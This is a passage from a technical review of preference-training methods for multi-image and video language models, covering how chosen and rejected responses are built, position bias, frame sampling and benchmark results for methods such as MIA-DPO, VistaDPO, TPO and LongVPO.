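Shukla and colleagues' case for three levels of difficulty is less convincing. Training on Level 2 alone averaged 48.1, close to the 49.0 of the full mixture. Levels 2 and 3 together averaged 46.5, less than either level alone, and training on the levels in order of difficulty averaged 45.6. They also tested the search skill directly, with 500 questions about which of three to five images contained an object. S2H-DPO raised LLaVA-v1.5's accuracy by 6.9 points to 31.1%. If the three set sizes were equally common, guessing would score about 26%, so the trained model could still barely do the task.

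Newer models start well above these scores. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-Image Re-Representation in Multi-Image Understanding*, measured Qwen3-VL-8B at 64.4% on BLINK and 81.9% on Mantis-Eval. The best results of the trained 7B models above were 56.5% and 74.2%. S2H-DPO's run on Qwen3-VL-2B, with an average gain of 1.8 points, is the only one of these experiments on that family. Even that figure is uncertain, because two of the paper's tables seem to exchange the BLINK and Mantis-Eval columns and disagree about one of the scores before training. (The second table belongs to a comparison with GRPO.)

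Comparing images closely is still difficult for the newer model. On a test of detailed differences between images, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B scored 7.3% when it answered immediately and 46.1% when it first reasoned in text. With tools to crop, overlay and compare the images, it scored 59.9%. A developer should therefore try text reasoning and image tools before concluding that a model needs more preference pairs.

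### Whether low attention means a wrong answer

MIA-DPO assumes that an answer is unreliable if the model attended too little to the target, and it doesn't check that a rejected answer is wrong. The assumption fails when a model attends to the right image but answers incorrectly, and when it answers correctly with its attention spread widely.

Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Attention Divergence*, gave models a caption and several photographs and asked which photograph matched. In five examples where the matching photograph was fourth, attention was highest on that photograph, but the output favoured the third. MIA-DPO's attention threshold could miss such mistakes, so they would never be used as rejected responses.

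Five examples are weak evidence, but Xian and colleagues also ran a larger test with 1,000 questions, each about four similar-looking photographs. Choosing the photograph that received the most attention gave the right answer 42.4% of the time, while LLaVA-OneVision's own answers were right 49.6% of the time. Correcting for the average attention each position receives, regardless of content, raised the accuracy of the attention-based choice to 64.4%. Attention therefore contains useful information about which image is right, but an image's raw share depends partly on its position. Because MIA-DPO uses a fixed threshold, it may reject a correct answer when the target image is in a position that usually receives little attention. The studies used different models and may not have measured attention in the same layers, so the size of the problem for MIA-DPO is unknown.

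Liu and colleagues also tried a more direct check. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compared each answer with the known one, and answers that scored below 7 out of 10 became the rejected responses. The resulting model averaged 42.7 on the five tests, against 43.4 with the attention rule. This 0.7-point difference is smaller than the 0.9-point change from training MIA-DPO for two epochs instead of three, which suggests that the two selection methods work about equally well in practice. Every question in this data already has a known answer, so a developer could combine the methods by discarding the answers that match it and then using attention to select among the rest.

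### Unrelated images as practice for related ones

Each MIA-DPO question is about one target picture, and the best strategy is to ignore the others. Yang, Fang and colleagues describe such data as close to a single-image task. Many real questions require several pictures at once, such as what changed between two photographs of a room.

In tests by Li and colleagues, MIA-DPO made LLaVA-OV better at finding one image in a long document with anywhere from a few to over a hundred images. Its average rose from 71.7% to 81.1%, compared with 78.4% after supervised fine-tuning. But on MIBench, which includes comparison and reasoning across images, its score fell from 72.6% to 63.4% for reasoning about time and from 74.5% to 67.9% for logical reasoning. A model that has learned to ignore all images but one could be expected to do worse on such questions. These losses help explain why MIA-DPO lowered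 the model's overall average from 62.5 to 61.9.

The fall may have another cause. Li and colleagues list 28,900 pairs for MIA-DPO on LLaVA-OV, the same number that Liu and colleagues selected with LLaVA-v1.5. If these were the same pairs, LLaVA-OV was being trained to avoid another model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues selected a separate set of 23,100 pairs for InternLM-XC2.5, and MIA-DPO improved all five of that model's averages.

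CcDPO uses every image in the set, but its caption pairs use ordinary COCO photographs, which don't form a sequence. The swapped captions teach the model which description belongs to which image number, but not which event came first. On MuirBench's questions about putting images in order, LLaVA-OV's score fell with each stage of training, from 20.3% to 15.6%, 14.1% and then 13.0%. The same training raised Qwen2-VL's score from 9.3% to 18.8%. All these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so LLaVA-OV's decline suggests harm but doesn't prove it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CcDPO does not model time.

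Results in other MuirBench categories also varied between the models. The counting score rose from 24.7% to 39.3% on LLaVA-OV but only from 39.7% to 39.9% on Qwen2-VL. Scores for cartoons, geography and visual grounding (locating things in the images) fell on both models.

Yang, Fang and colleagues' method, CAPL, creates rejected responses that fail specifically at relating images. It blocks attention between the tokens of different images while the model generates the rejected response. If the question is whether Images 3 and 4 show the same number of apples, the rejected response might be "Yes, both show apples". For the chosen response, CAPL lets selected tokens in each image attend to the other images in both directions, and the result might be "No, there are three in Image 3 and two in Image 4". Another model, Qwen3, then refines the chosen response.

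This targets the right weakness, and Yang, Fang and colleagues report gains on multi-image tests for several models. But the refinement could give chosen responses a recognisable style, which would let the model distinguish them from rejected ones without using the images. CAPL also changes how the model's attention works, so comparing it with the original model doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs.

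### Sensitivity to image order

If someone shuffles the four photographs and asks which one shows a taxi, the model should pick the same photograph under its new number, but current open models often don't. *Looking Back and Forth* attributes this to one-way attention, and *PeRL* (2025) also reports inconsistent answers when only the order changes.

Xian and colleagues measured how much the order of the images affects a model's answers. With four randomly chosen photographs, LLaVA-OneVision-8B found the one that matched a caption 67.5% of the time, averaged over five shuffles. It picked the same photograph in all five shuffles for only 19.9% of the questions. Five independent attempts with 67.5% accuracy would all be right on about 14% of questions, so the model was only slightly more consistent than that. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was consistent on 6.6% of questions and InternVL3-8B on 18.5%.

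With eight photographs, LLaVA-OneVision chose position 7 in 49.0% of cases and never chose position 4. Its accuracy was 98.9% when the match was in position 7 and zero when it was in position 4. The model would score very well on a test that put most of the correct answers in its favoured positions. Telling it to avoid such bias reduced its accuracy with four photographs from 67.5% to 50.5%.

Most of these errors came from the model's position bias rather than a failure to recognise the photograph. Xian and colleagues estimated this bias for each position of the match by taking five examples and rotating the images so that the match appeared in every position. For a new question, they used attention to estimate where the match was and removed the corresponding bias from the output. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy to 98.7% and its consistency to 96.5%, with no training. When the photographs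 looked alike, accuracy rose only from 49.6% to 71.1%, so some of those mistakes came from failing to tell the photographs apart.

If developers collect rejected responses from a model's wrong answers to one fixed image order, many of the pairs may only teach it to avoid position 7. A better method is to show each set of images in several orders, renumber the question and responses to match, and put the target image in each position equally often. *PeRL* uses this kind of shuffling in reinforcement learning. MIA-DPO places its target at random, but selecting by attention can undo the balance, because more answers will fall below the threshold when the target is in a position that gets little attention. Developers need to recount how often the target appears in each position after filtering.

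None of the accuracy tables for MIA-DPO, CcDPO or S2H-DPO includes a consistency score, so it's unclear whether these methods make models less sensitive to image order. Measuring consistency takes only a few extra runs of a test with the images shuffled. The test should leave out questions such as "What happened after the man picked up the apples?", because their answers depend on the order of the images.

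## Building pairs about events in short videos

In a video, the order of the frames is part of what the model has to understand, whereas a model should find the photograph of a taxi wherever it comes in a set of images. Suppose an eight-second clip shows a man walking up to a red door, opening it, stepping inside and closing it behind him. Questions about the clip could be about the order of events (the door opens, then closes), how long something lasts (the door stays open for three seconds), the direction of motion (the man goes in, not out) or a cause (the door shuts because he pushes it, not because of the wind). The model also has to recognise that the man who closes the door is the one who opened it.

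Many questions that mention time don't test temporal understanding. If the options for "What does the man do after he walks up to the door?" are "opens it" and "paints it", a single frame of him pulling the handle is enough to answer. "Does he open the door or close it first?" is better, because both events happen in the clip. Even then, a model can guess from its language prior, since people usually open a door before closing it.

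### Wrong answers made from scrambled descriptions

A model's own descriptions can provide both responses in a preference pair. For *TEMPLE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 47,112 YouTube videos of one to three minutes and kept the 2,195 that moved through several distinct scenes. The model, Qwen2-VL, captioned each scene from two frames, with the previous scene as context, then merged the captions into a description of the whole video, which became the chosen response. For the rejected response, Li and colleagues dropped, shuffled or reversed the scene captions and had the model merge them again.

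Only the text was scrambled, so the model never watched a scrambled video while producing the rejected responses. One advantage is that a mistake in a scene caption, such as calling a red door brown, tends to appear in both responses and so has little effect on the comparison. This matters because the captions are unreliable. When Li and colleagues checked Qwen2-VL-7B's ordinary descriptions of 19 videos, 74.4% of the events described were real, and the descriptions included only 35.0% of the events in the videos. A drawback is that the rejected response can be recognizable from its text alone, since a shuffled story may read as incoherent and one with missing scenes will often be shorter.

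Training started with heavily damaged rejected responses and moved to lightly damaged ones. The rejected response used about one in 16 scene captions at the easiest level and half of them at the hardest. The rule for shuffling is less clear. Li and colleagues describe dividing the scenes into blocks and moving whole blocks, but by their formula, a 16-scene video would form a single block at the easiest level, leaving nothing to shuffle, so the actual procedure presumably differs.

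They also put preference training before supervised fine-tuning, which worked better than the other orders they tried. On the temporal perception questions in Video-MME, a general video test, the 7B model's score rose from 70.9% to 74.5%. All the scores reported for that category are consistent with a set of 55 questions, so the gain is probably two more correct answers. Vinoground gives stronger evidence. It shows a model two clips whose captions use similar words in a different order, and the model has to match the clips to the captions. Accuracy at choosing captions was 37.2%, against 34.6% with supervised fine-tuning alone and 25% from guessing. On Vinoground as a whole, the 2B model did no better than with supervised fine-tuning alone.

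The pairs did not transfer reliably to other models. When Li and colleagues used the 7B model's pairs to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its Vinoground average fell from 31.3 to 27.5. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already lowered it to 28.7, so the pairs caused only part of the fall.

### Pairs for responses, events and objects

*VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses human annotations of 3,878 videos, which give the times of relevant events, the frames that show them and boxes around the objects involved. The resulting 7,200 questions each have one chosen and two rejected answers. For the door clip, one rejected answer could be "He closes the door and then opens it", which concerns the right events, and the other "He waters the garden", which is unrelated to the video. The loss gives the first kind a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.3.

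The method also compares visual inputs at three scales. It contrasts the true video with another video, the segment containing the event with a segment that lacks it, and a key frame with a copy that has the object masked. For the door clip, the contrasting inputs would be a video of something else, the seconds before the man touches the handle, and a frame with the door masked. Another term compares the responses token by token.

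Huang and colleagues tested each part on Video-LLaVA-7B with VideoHallucer, which pairs a question about something in the video with a question about something invented. The main score counts only pairs where the model answers both questions correctly.

| Training of Video-LLaVA-7B | VideoHallucer score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8% |
| Plain DPO on the new pairs | 38.1% |
| Two kinds of rejected answer | 39.8% |
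| Adding the whole-video comparison | 46.6% |
| Adding the event comparison | 49.4% |
| Adding the object and token comparisons | 54.3% |

Plain DPO on the new pairs produced more than half of the improvement. The event comparison, the part designed to handle time, raised the score by 2.8 points when the parts were added one by one, and removing only that part from the full method lowered the score by 1.3 points. The paper's main comparisons don't include supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, so it's unclear how much the rejected answers contributed.

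Huang and colleagues report that reversed videos make better altered inputs than random ones, with an accuracy of 67.2% for reversed videos and 54.3% for random ones. These figures are also the finished method's scores on EventHallusion and VideoHallucer, respectively, so they may not be comparable. The method they describe still uses random videos.

A more informative experiment reversed the videos in VideoHallucer's questions about time and changed the answers to match. Accuracy fell sharply for Video-LLaVA and for a version of it trained with Hound-DPO, an earlier video method, but only slightly for VistaDPO. Changing the answers was essential, and the need to do so makes reversal difficult to use in training.

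### When the altered clip still supports the answer

There are two ways to reverse the door clip. One is to play the frames in reverse order. The other is to cut the clip in half and show the closing before the opening, with each half playing forwards. The two methods change the answers to different questions.

| Question | True clip | Every frame backwards | Halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the door open or close first? | It opens | It opens | It closes |
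| Does the man go in or come out? | He goes in | He comes out | He goes in |
| What colour is the door? | Red | Red | Red |

The first row is easy to get wrong because playing the whole clip backwards doesn't change the answer to "what happened first?". A closing door looks like an opening door in reverse, so a clip of a door opening and then closing still shows it opening first. To change the answer, a developer has to swap the two events and keep the frames within each event in their original order.

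Neither kind of reversal changes the colour of the door. If a developer makes an input pair from the colour question, with the reversed clip as the altered input, the input loss lowers the probability of "red" for that clip, even though "red" is still the correct answer. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call such clips "false-rejected" in *PaMi-VDPO*.

They measured the harm by training LLaVA-OV-7B separately on two sets of 3,000 questions, one that GPT-4o had identified as depending on time and one drawn at random from the same data. Both sets used clips with shuffled frames as the altered inputs. Training on the time-dependent questions reduced hallucination and preserved performance on general video tests, while the random questions lowered general performance and made training less stable.

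Drastically altering a clip avoids false rejections but teaches the model little. When Ding and colleagues took the altered clip from an unrelated video, the loss fell quickly but test scores barely improved. Using a different part of the same video improved hallucination scores by 3.5 points, though general scores fell by 1.1. Reversing the clip improved hallucination scores by only 1.0 point.

PaMi-VDPO makes two altered clips for each question and gives more weight to the one that changes the model's output more. One is usually another stretch of the same video and the other a shuffled version of the clip. With *h* as the scaled log-ratio, *m* as the true clip and *m′ᵢ* as the altered ones, the loss is

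$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(h(m,y) - \sum_i \alpha_i\, h(m'_i,y)\Big), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{d_i}}{\sum_j e^{d_j}}
$$

Here *dᵢ* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities differ between the altered clip and the true one. If shuffling leaves the answer "red" as likely as before, *dᵢ* is near zero and the shuffled clip gets less weight.

Unless the software sums the divergence over many tokens, the lower-weighted clip still gets at least a third of the weight, because the divergence between two distributions cannot exceed 0.69 in natural logarithms. This fits the experiments, in which equal weights improved the hallucination score by 4.6 points and the weighted version by 5.3, while a version with only one altered clip gained 2.6. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using two different alterations, not from weighting them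 unequally.

The weights also sum to one, so the method trains on a false pair even when neither clip changes the answer. The divergence is computed from the model in training, so a model that ignores frame order will give the same output for the original and shuffled clips, even when the question is about order. The method then gives less weight to the shuffled clip, which could have taught the model to use frame order.

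Selecting the questions first is more direct, if someone can check that the alteration changes the answer. Another option is to give the altered clip its own correct answer. If the halves of the door clip are swapped, "it closes" becomes the chosen response and "it opens" the rejected one. Huang and colleagues used this idea for testing but not for training. The idea resembles the two-way loss that Wu and colleagues used for edited photographs.

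### Answers from habit or from a misleading prompt

Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Temporal Inconsistency*, measured how often models answer with the usual order of events instead of the order in the video. They rearranged the segments of 562 instructional videos and asked models for the sequence shown. One option gave the rearranged order, another gave the normal order, and the other two were also wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67.1% on the original videos to 16.8% on the rearranged ones, below the 25% expected from guessing. It chose the normal order on 82.3% of the questions it had first answered correctly.

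In a second test, the video stayed intact but the prompt described its events in the wrong order. GPT-4o did better on this test, with its accuracy falling from 83.6% to 57.9%. Most of the open models also lost more than half their accuracy on at least one of the two tests. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

PanoDPO, the training method from the same paper, addresses both problems by adding two terms to plain DPO. The video term is an ordinary input term that uses a shuffled clip as the altered input. The text term adds a misleading statement to the question, such as "The man closes the door before opening it." The video still shows the door opening first, so the correct answer stays the same, and the loss raises that answer's probability under the misleading prompt relative to the plain one. An input term does the opposite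 with an altered video, although Liang and colleagues call both the altered clips and the altered questions "rejected".

They trained LLaVA-OV-7B on an extended version of an existing preference set of about 17,000 pairs. To limit lucky guesses, they asked each question four times with the options in different positions, and counted a question as correct if the model got it right at least three times. On rearranged videos, the score rose from 8.8% to 16.6%, compared with 9.6% for plain DPO. Random guessing would score about 5%, and the trained model still failed on most questions. With misleading prompts, the score rose from 11.7% to 15.3%.

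Each term mainly helped with the problem it targeted. Leaving out the video term lowered the rearranged-video score to 12.4%, and leaving out the text term lowered the misleading-prompt score to 12.9%. Shuffled frames also worked better than cropped or blank ones, which gave scores of 13.7% and 14.3% on rearranged videos. The comparison labelled "supervised fine-tuning" has the same scores as the original model, so it doesn't show what further supervised training on similar data would achieve.

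PanoDPO doesn't check whether shuffling changes the answer to a particular question, yet its scores on three general video tests rose by 2.7 to 3.3 points. False rejections may do less damage when the loss also contains response pairs. Ding and colleagues' version with one altered clip had no such pairs, but the two studies used different data, so this is only a possible explanation. Some reinforcement-learning methods similarly reward a model for doing better with ordered frames than with shuffled ones.

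### Ranking several captions

An ordinary preference pair doesn't record how wrong the rejected response is. For the door clip, "a man opens a blue door" and "a woman paints a fence" would both be rejected captions, though the first is nearly correct. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, use a whole sequence of captions instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, starts with a good description and introduces one error at a time, keeping all the earlier ones:

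1. A man opens a red door, steps inside and closes it.
2. A man opens a blue door, steps inside and closes it.
3. A man opens a blue door, steps outside and closes it.

Each caption keeps the previous caption's errors and adds a new one, so the order is clear without human ranking. The captions also stay similar in length and structure, which makes them harder to rank by style.

Training uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends DPO's pairwise comparison to a full ranking. With *hᵢ* as the scaled log-ratio of the caption in place *i*, the loss for *n* captions is

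$$
\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} e^{h_j}}
$$

The first fraction is the probability of picking the best caption out of all of them. The next is the probability of picking the second-best from those that remain, and so on. With two captions, this is the DPO loss.

Before training, all three log-ratios are zero and the loss is 1.79. If they become 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2, the loss is 1.38. If the last two values are swapped, so that the worst caption scores above the middle one, the loss is 1.68. An objective that only separates the best caption from the others would give the same loss for both orderings.

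Blume and colleagues trained two small models, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 8,000 chains from each of two video collections. An automatic judge scored their captions from one to ten. Ranking scored 0.07 to 0.15 points higher than DPO for relevance, descriptiveness and the order of events. People comparing PerceptionLM's captions preferred ranking to DPO for 56 of 100 videos, which could easily be chance. On a multiple-choice test with long answers, both methods scored 64.4% with PerceptionLM, and ranking scored 0.6 percentage points higher than DPO with Qwen2.5-VL.

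For PerceptionLM, one of the two models, the contrast between good and bad captions mattered more than the ranking. On the order of events in the PE-Video collection, it scored 6.07 after supervised fine-tuning, 7.78 after DPO and 7.93 after ranking. Qwen2.5-VL scored 7.64, 7.60 and 7.75, so DPO did no better than supervised fine-tuning and ranking added little.

Ranking also takes more compute. A chain of five captions requires five runs of the model being trained and five of the reference model, instead of two of each, and another model has to write the damaged captions one after another. Blume and colleagues needed an extra loss on the correct caption to keep the model from losing its ability to generate text. They also had to train the vision encoder, which many projects leave frozen. With the encoder frozen, Qwen2.5-VL scored 7.34 for relevance after ranking and 7.33 after DPO. Training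 the encoder raised those scores to 7.46 and 7.35. Because the gains are so small, plain DPO on the first two captions of each chain is a sensible starting point.

### Giving serious errors more weight

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, keep two captions per example but label how serious the error is. Their subject is limb movement, including which person moves, which arm or leg they use and in which shot. If the man in the door clip uses his left hand, the errors could look like this:

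| Error in the rejected caption | Example | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right missing | He opens the door with one hand | 0.5 |
| Action left out | He stands at the door | 1 |
| Left and right swapped | He opens the door with his right hand | 1.5 |
| Invented action | He kicks the door open | 2 |

Their method, GM-DPO, uses the severity *S* in two places:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -(1+\alpha S)\log \sigma\big(h(m,y_w) - h(m,y_l) - \gamma S\big)
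$$

The term γS requires a larger gap between the captions for a serious error, and the factor 1 + αS gives that pair more weight in the loss. Suppose the gap is 1 and both constants are 0.5. Plain DPO gives a loss of 0.31 whatever the error. With GM-DPO, the loss is 0.48 for the missing "left" and 1.39 for the invented kick, so training keeps widening the gap in the second pair long after plain DPO would have largely stopped.

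This needs no more model runs than DPO, but somebody has to decide how serious each error is, for example that swapping hands is three times as serious as not mentioning the hand. Wang and colleagues made 125,000 pairs by editing captions that experts had verified, with each error confined to one shot. Ten people tried to tell original captions from edited ones without seeing the video, and were right 49.6% of the time. The edits therefore have no obvious style, though a content-blind probe might still find clues that people miss, such as the absence of "left" or "right".

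They tested three models on FlexBench, a new benchmark of 660 videos averaging 19 seconds. Its main score runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts points for incorrect claims. Qwen3-8B scored 21.08 after supervised fine-tuning, 19.66 after plain DPO and 23.06 after GM-DPO, so treating all errors alike was worse than using no rejected captions. On the other two models, GM-DPO beat DPO by 2.02 and 2.71 points. Unlike Blume and colleagues, they kept the vision encoders frozen.

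FlexBench uses the same severity scale as the training, so some of GM-DPO's lead may come from learning the test's priorities. That can't explain all of it, because a version of the score without penalties also rose, from 28.86 with DPO to 30.52 with GM-DPO. The trained model was still poor at the task. It scored 9.30 on movements, as opposed to postures, while the best model on that measure, Qwen-3.8-Max, scored 33.50.

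### Why the results don't give a ranking of methods

The table shows one main test for each method. Scores are percentages, except for caption chains, which are scored from 1 to 10, and graded pairs, which are scored from −100 to 100. A dash means there is no separate result for that kind of training.

| Method and model | Training data | Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Plain DPO | New method |
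|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPLE, Qwen2-VL-7B | 25,540 pairs | Vinoground average | 23.7 | 23.6 | – | 26.3 |
| VistaDPO, Video-LLaVA-7B | 7,200 questions | VideoHallucer | 17.8 | – | 38.1 | 54.3 |
| PaMi-VDPO, LLaVA-OV-7B | about 10,000 examples | VideoHallucer | 48.5 | 50.1 | 51.2 | 53.8 |
| PanoDPO, LLaVA-OV-7B | about 17,000 pairs, extended | Rearranged videos | 8.8 | – | 9.6 | 16.6 |
| Caption chains, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8,000 chains per collection | Event order on PE-Video | 6.63 | 7.64 | 7.60 | 7.75 |
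| Graded pairs, Qwen3-8B | 125,000 pairs | FlexBench | 19.61 | 21.08 | 19.66 | 23.06 |

Models trained with VistaDPO and PaMi-VDPO score within a point of each other on VideoHallucer, but their base models were more than 30 points apart. VistaDPO's much larger gain partly reflects how badly its base model, Video-LLaVA, did before training. PaMi-VDPO's base model already answered half of the question pairs correctly, so it had less room to improve.

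PaMi-VDPO and PanoDPO are easier to compare because both started from LLaVA-OV-7B and were tested on Video-MME. Plain DPO scored 58.8% in each study, while PaMi-VDPO scored 58.5% and PanoDPO 60.9%. But the two studies used different training data and different numbers of frames. The PaMi-VDPO study used 8 frames per clip in training and 32 in testing, while the PanoDPO study used 32. TEMPLE used up to 100 frames in training and 64 in testing.

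The number of frames also determines which pairs make sense. With eight frames spread over a one-minute clip, more than seven seconds pass between one frame and the next, long enough for the man to open the door, go in and close it again. A pair about the order of these events would then be useless. With the same number of frames, longer recordings leave even wider gaps.

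## Building pairs for long videos

Sixty-four frames spread evenly over an hour of video are about 56 seconds apart, so a five-second event has a 9% chance of appearing in one of them. Suppose a man in the video takes five seconds to hide a key under a flowerpot. Someone who has watched the whole recording writes a preference pair for the question "Where does he leave the key?", with "under the flowerpot" as the chosen response and "on the kitchen table" as the rejected one. About nine times in ten, the model gets no frame of the event, and in those cases training on the pair teaches it to guess.

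Using more frames reduces the problem but takes more tokens. In *LongVPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 32 frames at about 8,192 tokens for InternVL2.5-8B, an open model, or 256 tokens a frame. At that rate, an hour of video takes the following numbers of tokens.

| Frames from one hour | Gap between frames | Chance of catching a five-second event | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 56 s | 9% | 16,384 |
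| 128 | 28 s | 18% | 32,768 |
| 512 | 7 s | 71% | 131,072 |
| 720 | 5 s | 100% | 184,320 |

Questions about the order of events are harder because the model needs a frame from each event. A sample of 64 frames would include both of two five-second events less than 1% of the time, if the two chances are independent. Sampling also causes a problem for input pairs, because blacking out the five seconds with the key usually changes none of the 64 frames. The true and altered inputs are then identical, so the input loss can't fall.

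A developer has to check each pair against the frames the model will receive in training, not the full video. If those frames lack the evidence needed to answer, the chosen response should be "I can't tell from these frames" and the rejected one a confident answer. Otherwise, the pair can stay as it is. The developer also has to store the frame times with the pair, since the right answer can change with the number of frames.

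### When "cannot tell" is the right answer

*VirtueBench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to testing. It takes questions from six existing video tests, and annotators wrote a separate answer for each of up to five sampling levels, from 64 to 1,024 frames. Where the frames missed the evidence, the only correct response was to say that the video doesn't provide enough information. Of 25 models, the best declined to answer over 70% of such questions and the worst almost none. Removing the instruction not to guess cut the rate by nearly half for most of the models that had been declining. Ordinary long-video tests reward guessing. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-VL-72B said it couldn't tell and was marked wrong, while LLaVA-Video-72B guessed and was marked right.

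A model's stated confidence is a poor way to find the affected pairs. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash the same 300 questions with up to 18 frames per video and then with six, and the model's median confidence was 0.9 both times. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, but checking the frame times directly is more reliable anyway.

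*Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats refusal as the preferred response when the video doesn't contain the answer, and its framework allows training with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Its questions are about things that aren't in the video, such as the breed of a cat in a video without a cat. A developer working with long videos would have to add questions about events between the frames. The paper also defines an excessive refusal score, the share of answerable questions that the model answered correctly before training and refuses afterwards.

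Training a model to refuse can make it refuse too often. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse whenever the answer wasn't visible. The model then refused 15.7% of questions that the video did answer, up from 2.7%, and 91.6% of questions for which the video gave a useful clue. A second version changed only the 147 training examples with a clue, replacing the refusal with a hedged guess. For the hidden key, that might be "Probably under the flowerpot, because he is crouching beside it." This version refused only 2.1% of the answerable questions and made an appropriate guess on 40.4% of the questions with a clue, compared with 1.6% before training. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning and clips of up to a minute, so the figures may differ for DPO on long videos. Still, it suggests reserving "cannot tell" for frames that contain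 no useful clue.

Videos that lack the evidence for an answer should also look realistic. Two commercial models in the same study refused 43% to 73% of questions about blank clips, but only 27% to 40% of questions that real footage didn't answer. Pairs made by blanking the video may therefore teach a model to recognise blank video rather than to notice when real footage lacks the answer.

### Answers from the right and wrong frames

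*Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TPO, which gets both the chosen and rejected responses from the model being trained by giving it different frames. An image model captions each frame of a video segment, and GPT-4o-mini writes questions from the captions. The model being trained answers each question from the segment's frames to produce the chosen response, and from frames elsewhere in the video or a random subset of the segment's frames to produce the rejected one.

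In one example, the question is about a quotation below a mural. When given the right segment, the model copied out the quotation and named John Lewis as the speaker. Without it, the model gave a slogan from a different frame. This is a good rejected response because the slogan does appear in the video. Responses generated from incomplete frames can be easier to spot. For instance, one summary of an exercise video left out most of the exercises and was much shorter than the chosen summary.

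The model can also answer badly from the right frames or well from the wrong ones, so GPT-4o-mini reads the segment's captions and both responses, and discards the pair if the chosen response is wrong, the rejected one is better or the question is ambiguous. The LongVideoBench score rose by 2.9 points with this filter and 1.2 without it. But the filter checks the responses against the segment, not the frames used in training, so a pair could pass even if those frames don't show what the model needs to answer the question. Li and colleagues don't report how many frames they used in training.

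They made 10,000 pairs from 8,000 web videos and used them to train LongVA-7B, an open model designed for long inputs, with DPO plus a supervised term. Video-MME, whose videos last from 11 seconds to an hour, reports results by video length. These are accuracies in percent, without subtitles.

| Training of LongVA-7B | Short videos | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 50.4 | 46.2 |
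| Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses | 62.6 | 52.4 | 46.8 |
| TPO | 63.1 | 54.8 | 47.4 |

Scores on the longest videos improved least, by 1.2 points, and training on the chosen responses alone produced half of that gain. The contrast between chosen and rejected responses mattered more on MLVU, another long-video test, where supervised fine-tuning raised the score from 58.8 to 58.9 and TPO raised it to 61.7.

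That MLVU result depended on mixing the two kinds of rejected response equally. Neither kind helped on its own, with scores of 58.7 for only incomplete frames and 58.5 for only irrelevant frames. Li and colleagues used only incomplete frames to train a stronger model, LLaVA-Video-7B, which gained just 0.3 points on MLVU but 2.3 on its Video-MME average.

### From short clips to long videos

TPO needs a model that can already handle long inputs, since the frozen reference model has to score responses to them. LongVPO starts from InternVL2.5-8B, a model trained on at most about 32 frames.

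Stage 1 builds an artificial long video by joining unrelated short clips. One clip is the anchor, and the question is about that clip only. The model's answer from the anchor is the chosen response, and its answer from another clip is the rejected one. If the anchor shows the man hiding the key and another clip shows a woman leaving her keys on a desk, the chosen response might be "under the flowerpot" and the rejected one "on a desk". The anchor goes in a random position, so the model can't learn to look in one place.

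The other clips must not contain the answer to the question. Huang and colleagues discard any clip whose visual vector is too similar to the anchor's, and can also have a language model check that the question is specific enough. When they deliberately included a similar clip, the MLVU score fell from 72.9 to 69.8, probably because some rejected responses were then correct.

The reference model scores both responses from the anchor alone, while the model in training gets the whole sequence:

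$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y_w) - u(y_l)]\big), \qquad u(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid m,q) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid a,q)
$$

Here *m* is the long input, *a* is the anchor clip and *u(y)* is again a response's log-ratio. Suppose the reference model, given only the anchor, assigns log-probabilities of −10 to the preferred response and −14 to the rejected one. At the start of training, the same model given the whole sequence might assign −13 and −12 because of the other clips. The log-ratios are then −3 and +2. With β at 0.1, the margin is −0.5 and the loss is 0.97, instead of the 0.69 at which ordinary DPO always starts. Pairs where the extra clips make the preferred response less likely relative to the rejected one therefore get more weight from the first step. The derivation of DPO still holds because both responses have the same long input and the same reference, so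 the *Z* terms cancel.

Joined clips have no story, so Stage 2 uses real long videos. The model captions each scene in turn, using the earlier captions as context. Qwen2.5-32B, a language model, then uses the captions to write a question whose answer depends on several scenes and to list the relevant scenes. The rejected response is the model's answer when some of those scenes are missing, or when it sees only irrelevant scenes. The paper describes the chosen response in one place as the model's answer from the full video, and in another as its answer from the key scenes only. The difference matters because an answer from closely sampled key scenes can contain details that the training frames miss.

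Stage 1 used 10,000 pairs and Stage 2 used 6,000, with up to 128 frames per input. The table gives accuracy in percent for InternVL2.5-8B. The second column and the last two are for tests with up to 512 frames.

| Test and average length | Original, 64 frames | Original, 512 frames | After Stage 1 | After Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVBench, 16 seconds | 72.0 | 72.0 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| LongVideoBench, 8 minutes | 60.0 | 62.7 | 65.4 | 66.6 |
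| MLVU, 11 minutes | 68.9 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
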